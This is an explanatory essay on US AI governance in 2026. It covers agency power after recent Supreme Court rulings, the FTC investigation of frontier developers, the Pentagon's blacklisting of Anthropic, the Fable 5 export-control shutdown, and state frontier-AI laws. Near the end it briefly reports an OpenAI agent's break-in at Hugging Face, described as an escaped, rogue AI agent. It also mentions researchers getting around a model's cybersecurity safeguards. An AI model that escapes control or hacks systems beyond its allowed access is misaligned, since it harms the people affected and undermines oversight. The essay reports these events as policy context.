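Federal agencies can apply existing laws to AI while Congress debates new ones. Congress often writes laws in broad terms and lets agencies decide what those terms require in particular cases, which is known as delegation. In 1938, for example, it banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without listing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, can therefore apply it to kinds of business that didn't exist in 1938.

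*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FTC used those words to make policy on data security. The agency sued companies that had failed to protect their customers' data, arguing that careless security was an unfair practice. Most settled, agreeing to adopt specific safeguards and submit to outside audits. An agency could try the same approach with AI, but three Supreme Court rulings since 2022 have made it riskier to adapt existing laws in this way.

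### Three rulings on agency power

The first ruling, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned the Clean Air Act, which tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The Obama administration thought this allowed it to push utilities from coal toward gas and renewable energy. The Court disagreed, relying on what it called the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court was especially suspicious because the EPA had found its power in a little-used part of an old law, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as a threat to new AI rules.

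*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions too. Since 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. An agency now loses if the judge finds its reading reasonable but slightly less convincing than another, a case it would have won before 2024. Judges may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency's discretion.

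The third ruling concerned who controls an agency. Five commissioners run the FTC, and by law the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without claiming any of these grounds. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices sided with him and overruled a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf.

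The FTC keeps its powers under some 80 statutes, but the president now has far more control over how it uses them. The Supreme Court's decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that similar protections against firing commissioners without cause are now legally precarious at dozens of other commissions. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protections on the same day.

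Congress therefore probably can't create an AI commission whose members are protected from being fired by the president. It could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority for major decisions, so that one party couldn't act alone. But a president who wanted no AI regulation could then fire enough members to stop the commission from acting.

### Could an agency require safety tests?

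The Commerce Department might rely on the Defense Production Act to order frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the results and withhold any model that failed. This 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the government to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce has mostly used this power to survey industries important to defense, and by 2024 it had not surveyed the AI industry for 30 years.

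President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on this section. The order required developers of powerful models to report on the models' training, security and safety test results. Trump rescinded it in 2025, before any court ruled on whether the requirement was lawful.

If a developer challenged the new order, a judge would probably consider its three duties separately:

- **Reporting existing test results** is the easiest to defend, because the results are plainly information. Bullock and colleagues found the main public arguments against Biden's requirement legally dubious. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more skeptical of using the act for AI. They think the section mainly helps officials find weak points in the country's supply chains.
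- **Running new tests** is harder to defend. Commerce would have to argue that a power to obtain information includes a power to make companies produce it. Surveys already do this to a small extent, but testing a frontier model could take a team of experts weeks. After *Loper Bright*, the judge wouldn't have to defer to Commerce's reading.
- **Withholding a model that failed** goes well beyond collecting information. Commerce would need a different legal basis, and the major questions doctrine would be a serious obstacle. It would be using an old law to control a major industry, while Congress had considered bills to require such tests and passed none of them.

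Gridlock therefore denies the agency a new law and gives companies an argument against a bold use of the old one. Even if Commerce had the authority, the judge would still check whether it had followed the required procedures and explained its choices, such as where it set the threshold for passing.

The act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the last defense authorization extended it by only eight months, to September 30, 2026. It seems to have remained in force after that date, since Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked it on October 22 to support oil production.

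The FTC could instead sue a developer for releasing a model without adequate tests. A practice is legally unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by skipping a test that would have reduced its customers' expected losses by $10 million. That looks unfair, but the FTC would have to prove the $10 million figure, perhaps for a kind of accident that has never happened. Bullock and colleagues think a series of settlements could temporarily substitute for licensing, but they conclude that existing laws can't support a comprehensive licensing system for frontier models.

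Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative in May 2026. Developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation two or three weeks to test a powerful model before releasing it. If the center found a serious cyber danger, the government's cybersecurity agency could use an existing emergency fund to help businesses and local governments prepare, but only after deciding that a significant incident was likely imminently. The plan needs no new law, but a developer could refuse to take part or drop out when a competitor was about to release a better model.

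### Who should make the important choices

Defenders say the rulings return important choices to elected officials. Capozzi (2025) argues that the Constitution requires Congress itself to legislate on important subjects, and that readers would expect a law to grant important powers clearly. This argument is strong for AI, because a licensing system could decide which companies survive. Bullock and colleagues, who looked for every existing power the government might use, agree that presidents should not normally create such a system without Congress.

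Critics reply that Congress often chooses broad words deliberately, so a judge who narrows them overrides elected officials. In a critical history of the major questions doctrine, Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) trace how it grew out of ordinary methods of interpreting laws and stress that courts should avoid interfering inappropriately with the elected branches. Also, when Congress is gridlocked, returning a choice to it usually means nothing changes.

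Both sides have a point, but the rulings require less detail than critics sometimes suggest. Congress has to make clear that an agency has a power, but it doesn't have to write the technical rules. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, the stalled bill on frontier models, sets a broad standard. It defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

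Suppose a model offers $2 billion in benefits but could cause a $100 billion disaster. The model meets the standard if the chance of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, which makes it $3 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, so whoever estimates it has great power over the result. If Congress expressly gave that job to an agency, a court would probably respect the choice, though it could still reject a badly reasoned estimate.

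Congress would also need to say how far the agency may change the rules later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference as obstacles to updating a definition quickly. A law that covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power should expressly let the agency replace that measure when it stops identifying the dangerous models.

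Congress still finds it harder to grant power clearly than vaguely. Legislators who disagree can sometimes settle on a vague phrase because each side expects a favorable interpretation. The rulings make such compromises less useful, since a vague phrase may now give the agency no power over the issue that matters most.

*Slaughter* also makes delegation harder. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, legislators delegate only to an agency both sides accept. An agency that follows the president would often fail that test, because its policy could swing between sides after an election. Democrats may hesitate to give Trump's appointees power over AI companies, and Republicans may worry about what a later Democratic president would do with it.

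Congress also could not easily take the power back. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the *Slaughter* decision, pointed out that a president would probably veto any attempt, so Congress might need two thirds of both chambers. His solution is to return legislative and judicial powers from the agencies to Congress and the courts, which Pacific Legal Foundation's *Justice Gorsuch charts the path* endorses. That would leave a gridlocked Congress with even more to do on AI.

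The rulings can also help an administration that doesn't want to regulate. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Lasting Deregulation by Disavowing Agency Authority* describes how the Trump administration has defended deregulation by arguing that agencies never had the power to regulate. If the courts agree, a later president can't restore the rules without a new law. But the courts may disagree, because after *Loper Bright* judges don't have to defer to an agency's view that it lacks authority.

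### Who has the expertise

The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, wrote detailed studies of new technology for congressional committees. By the end, it cost about $20 million a year. The new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money, and also cut House committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has since taken on some of this work. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could reopen the office by funding it in a spending bill. That would be much easier than passing an AI safety law, and it would help members judge what developers tell them.

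Agencies have more specialists than Congress, but those specialists' job security is weakening. The Trump administration created a job category that makes civil servants who influence policy much easier to fire, and it expects the category to cover about 50,000 people. Supporters reasonably say that elected leaders need officials who will carry out their policies, but an expert who is easy to fire has less reason to report that an AI model the White House favors is dangerous.

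The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main source of expertise on frontier models. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and tests models that developers share voluntarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think it has some of the best technical talent in Washington, but that neither developers nor other officials have to follow its advice. CAISI played only a minor role in this year's decisions to restrict Anthropic's models through export controls.

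The center has also had an unstable year. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent institute became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

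The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September, Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By November the center still had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others hope the White House connection will bring it more attention and money.

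The center could use the money. It gets $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets roughly six to eight times as much, according to comparisons by Transformer and the Associated Press. Transformer also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute, but not the American center, with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models. This suggests that the funding gap affects results, but the difference may partly reflect what the American center was allowed to disclose.

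The House bill to put the center into law would give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also supports more funding and told Congress that the government struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more at a company. A law would make the center harder to abolish, but testing would stay voluntary unless Congress also required it.

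### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has legal powers that CAISI lacks, and in the summer of 2026 it began using them to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation also covers METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency sent the two developers civil subpoenas in October. Less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

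The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages. The agency wants records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. It is asking whether the two companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behavior by their models, much as it once asked whether companies took reasonable care of customers' data. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also suggested that developers should be liable when an AI agent they instruct in a cybersecurity test hacks someone.

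The investigation shows that the FTC can use its existing authority over frontier developers without new legislation. It can compel them to provide information that CAISI can only request. If it finds a violation, it could seek a settlement that requires outside audits. In several earlier cases, it made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. It can also act before anyone is hurt, because the law covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury.

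Consumer protection law covers only part of the problem. It fits a chatbot that misleads its users fairly well, but Bullock and colleagues cite commentators who call it an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so a rival might wait until it is sued to comply.

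The ban on deception could discourage openness, because a developer that publishes detailed safety promises gives the FTC more statements to check than one that publishes almost nothing. The FTC could still accuse the less open developer of unfair practices, but it would have to prove likely injury and weigh that injury against the practices' benefits.

After *Slaughter*, the investigation also depends heavily on the president. Ferguson sits on Trump's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulation. A president could press the FTC to drop a well-founded case against a favored company or pursue a weak one against a critic. State officials are harder for a president to control, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same week the FTC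 sent its subpoenas.

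## Governing AI by executive order, export control and contract

The FTC is investigating frontier developers under a law that Congress wrote for businesses in general. In 2026 the Trump administration also used powers that Congress had created mainly for other purposes. It blacklisted Anthropic after a contract dispute and later used export controls to force two of the company's models offline.

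### Why presidents act alone

Political scientists use the term unilateral action for policy that a president makes without a new law, often by giving orders to federal agencies. In *Power without Persuasion* (2003), William Howell explained that gridlock makes this attractive because the president acts first and Congress can reverse him only by passing a law, which he can veto. Gridlock therefore protects his order just as it protects an old statute.

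The president still can't go as far as he likes. Suppose again that 0 is the tightest control of frontier models and 10 is none. The median senator wants 4, the 67th wants 7, current policy is at 5, and the president wants 9. If he moves policy to 9, the 67th senator will accept any bill that brings it back to between 5 and 9, so Congress can override a veto and return policy to 5. If he stops at 7, the 67th senator won't vote to change it and the order survives, even though most senators wanted tighter control than the original 5.

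Howell found that presidents issued more major orders when weak majorities left Congress unable to act, but fewer when the other party controlled it. Gridlock may therefore tempt Trump to act alone in 2027, while a hostile Congress gives him some reason to be cautious. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner add in *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency* (2020) that presidents also hold back when they expect the public to object.

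A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Sharece Thrower's 2017 study found that presidents are more likely to revoke orders from predecessors whose ideology is far from their own. Trump followed this pattern when he rescinded Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after returning to office.

If this continues, people may stop expecting legislation. A legislator who can get what she wants from a president of her own party has less reason to compromise with the other party. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, for example, came after Congress had twice declined to ban them. But it is hard to show that expectations have changed much, and members of both parties kept writing AI bills throughout 2026.

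### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began with a contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history. The terms under which the Pentagon used Claude had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human involvement. In July 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

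That fall it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

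After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal designations followed on March 3. The next morning, the official who had written the Pentagon's justification emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a procurement law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 the judge ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She found no evidence that the company could access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism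 and denied it a chance to respond before the punishment began. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority also found that the designation was unrelated to Anthropic's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted.

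The appeals court's reading is so broad that the Pentagon could treat any major AI developer as a supply chain risk, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority accepted its word on both points fairly readily.

For now, an injunction blocks the first designation and the second remains in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defense work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek,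 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should limit the military

The government's main argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the justification, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

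Dean Ball condemns the government's treatment of Anthropic but accepts part of this argument. He says the maker of a fighter jet can reasonably tell the military that the jet isn't certified to fly above a certain altitude, but it would be odd for the maker to forbid the military to fly there. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons resembles the technical warning, because the company thinks today's models aren't good enough, while its limit on surveillance is closer to a policy.

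However, a company does not veto a military operation by declining to sell something for a particular use. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The California judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but she ruled that the much broader punishment was unlawful, including the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

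Another problem with the government's position is that "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the only limit, and Congress hasn't updated the law for AI. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records from 50 million phones. A team of analysts could study a few thousand of the owners, while an AI system might write a profile of every one. The purchase would still be lawful, but it would now be a form of mass surveillance. The government is probably right that a supplier's contract is a poor place to settle this, but the best alternative is a statute, and neither side had one to rely on.

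### The argument of *Clawed*

Ball sees the dispute as a symptom of the American republic's decline. In *Clawed*, an essay he published in Hyperdimensional in March, he compares the republic to a dying patient and the dispute to a death rattle. But he thinks the republic could be reborn, as he believes it has been before. Persuasion also published the essay, under the title *The Meaning of Anthropic vs the Pentagon*.

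Ball argues that someone who wants to restrict military AI would normally get Congress to pass a law, but people who want a result soon, rather than in 15 years, now put off legislation and look for a faster tool. That tool is often badly suited to the job, as a defense contract is to setting surveillance policy. Presidents are especially impatient because they can count on only one term. As a result, he says, governance becomes improvised and depends more on the executive, whose decisions can be arbitrary. He cites the administration's attempt to harm or even destroy Anthropic over terms the administration had accepted. He also distinguishes democratic control of AI from government control.

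The claim about Congress is partly right, because Congress has passed no safety duties for frontier developers. But "a joke" is too strong. Congress put rules on the Pentagon's use of AI into the last defense act, and it could add limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons to the next one if the president didn't veto it. The exaggeration could also do harm, because people who believe it have less reason to push for legislation.

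Gridlock is less clearly the cause of what happened to Anthropic. It helps explain why no statute settled which limits a supplier may set. But under existing law, the Pentagon could have canceled the contract and bought a model without restrictions from a competitor. It chose to punish the company as well, and a more productive Congress might not have prevented that.

Ball has better evidence that the government's treatment of Anthropic was arbitrary. Besides Hegseth's incompatible threats and the friendly email, the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, while the government was still defending the blacklist. However, the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision.

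Ball's distinction between democratic and government control also seems correct. Officials act democratically when they stay within laws that elected representatives passed and when courts can check them. Hegseth's order to contractors failed that test, in the California judge's view, because no statute authorized it. But this doesn't make control by Anthropic democratic, because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. The distinction is a good reason to hold officials to the law, but it gives companies no authority of their own.

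### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three months after the blacklisting, on June 2, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for the government to examine models before their release. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency would write the framework and that developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order is mainly about cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it continues a shift away from the concern with AI safety in Biden's order.

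The administration used a much stronger power ten days later. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model on June 9, and Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop it from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

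A White House official said the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government never publicly described a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

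The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a person who can use a model has only potential access to outputs that don't exist yet, which Commerce itself has said is not enough to count as an export. Commerce might have controlled the models directly if its rules had included a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

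Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved American organizations. Because the two sides negotiated in private, other developers learned little about what the government would expect of them.

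OpenAI faced similar pressure that month. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organizations, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes. It said this should not become the long-term default.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The June order says it does not create a licensing requirement, under which a company would need permission before it could sell something. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it doesn't rely on any statute that would allow it. Even so, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

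The reasoning is that a request stops being voluntary when refusing it is risky enough. Suppose waiting 30 days for a review costs a developer $300 million in sales, while refusing carries a one-in-three chance of a shutdown that would cost $1.5 billion in lost sales and customers. The expected cost of refusing is $500 million, so a sensible developer would agree to the review even without a law requiring it.

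People with quite different politics have concluded that the voluntary framework is in practice a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, predicted in early June that the order would become a preapproval regime and said by the end of the month that it had.

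The argument is persuasive about the pressure on developers, but the word "system" may imply clearer rules than exist. A licensing law would specify which models need approval, what the test is and how a company can appeal. The administration finished its framework in August but didn't publish it, and Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the arrangement as the worst version of licensing, an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The public evidence also comes mostly from two episodes in one month, which don't show that the government would punish every developer that refused.

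### Orders and statutes compared

| | Executive action | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can take effect within hours | Often takes years to pass, but can then authorize fast action |
| Transparency | Officials can keep the terms secret | The text is public |
| Durability | The next president can revoke it | Lasts until it expires or Congress changes it |
| Legal limits | Needs a basis in an existing law or the Constitution | Needs only to respect the Constitution |
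| Room for favoritism | Large when officials deal with one company at a time | Smaller under general rules, though companies can help write them |

The best defense of the June order to Anthropic is that Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, faster than Congress can. If the model really had been about to help criminals break into hospitals, 19 days without it would have been a small loss, and even a perfectly drafted law would have come too late if it had passed a year later.

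This is a better argument for having an emergency power than for the way the administration improvised one. Congress would have to pass a law only once, and that law could let an agency suspend a dangerous model immediately, provided that the agency stated its reasons and a court reviewed the suspension within, say, ten days. The stalled FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary roughly this power. The Atlantic Council article recommends that the administration publish a clear process now, but argues that only legislation would bind the next administration too.

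Favoritism is a particular worry because Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when Commerce acted. The pressure on OpenAI suggests that the government had wider security concerns, but it doesn't rule out a grudge against Anthropic. In an essay that June, Amodei said the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed that its risks were unacceptable, but he also wanted protection against political favoritism. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein contrasts that proposal with the "standardless export letter" Anthropic received, which he says was based on disputed facts and personal conflicts. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" because it shapes the industry case by case while the administration says it opposes regulation.

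Courts can stop a president who goes beyond the law. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that a 1977 emergency powers law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, but six justices held that this doesn't include the power to tax them. Three of the six were appointed by Republican presidents, two of them by Trump. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of the Court's rulings has also left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download.

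The tariff ruling would do less to stop a president from using the same law against an AI model. Tariffs are a kind of tax, and the Constitution leaves taxation to Congress, while the 1977 law expressly allows a president to block some foreign transactions. Judges are also more cautious about military matters. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Anthropic designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict.

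Courts can also be slow. Trump collected the emergency tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against them, and the Fable 5 shutdown ended before any court was likely to have reached a final decision on it. After losing, Trump quickly announced new tariffs under a different law, but Congress had written limits into that law, which caps the tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them.

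## State legislatures and the fight over preemption

California and New York have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, while Congress has not. State lawmakers face fewer obstacles than members of Congress. In most states one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, and few legislatures have anything like the US Senate's 60-vote rule. Nebraska, where ending a filibuster takes 33 of 49 votes, is an exception. States also have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists.

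One-party control doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law, because governors sometimes resist their own party. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, returned the next year with a narrower one, SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the state senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and lawmakers later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

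### Two laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it. She had objected that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revision copied California's main definitions.

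Both laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these developers to:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
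- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents.

It also bars retaliation against employees who assess these risks and report a serious danger. New York's duties are similar, but the State Senate's text sets a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
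| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general |

New York's new office can add its own reporting requirements, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and it will charge large developers for its costs. These developers must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company and its owners, but the office doesn't decide whether the model is safe, so this is registration rather than licensing.

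Neither law sets a standard for how safe a model has to be. Companies write their own frameworks, and the state can penalize them for breaking their promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The fines are also small, since a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

SB 53's definition of an incident proved too narrow within months. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and most other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. The law therefore didn't cover the OpenAI agent's July break-in at Hugging Face, and Wiener now considers the narrowing a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California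 has since enacted SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organizations to verify companies' safety claims (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has turned to broader laws. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in November. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These claims don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, but a court must now decide whether such general terms cover an escaped AI agent.

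### Colorado starts over

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed a different risk, that AI would discriminate when it helped decide who got a job, a loan or an apartment. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent this. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked legislators to reconsider. They delayed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

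The new law drops that duty and the requirement for risk management programs, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). From January 2027, businesses must instead tell people when an automated system will help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to review the decision. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

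It seems fair to call Colorado's new AI law a retreat, because an explanation after a rejection is a weaker protection than a duty to prevent discrimination. The law's sponsor called the first version "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state did not back down, and the new law does give individuals clear rights and no longer exempts small businesses.

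Industry lobbying may have contributed to the change, and xAI sued the state in April. But Polis had wanted revisions from the start, and the working group whose plan the legislature adopted had begun work the previous fall, so the lawsuit probably did no more than speed up the change.

### How far one state's law reaches

A large state can set a standard for the whole country because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. Once a company has assessed a model's risks and published the results for California, people in Ohio can read them too. DLA Piper (2025) suggested that the California and New York laws together could become a de facto national standard. The stricter rule will often prevail, since a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by taking 15 days to report it to California. Colorado's law will spread less easily, because an employer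 can limit its notices to Colorado applicants.

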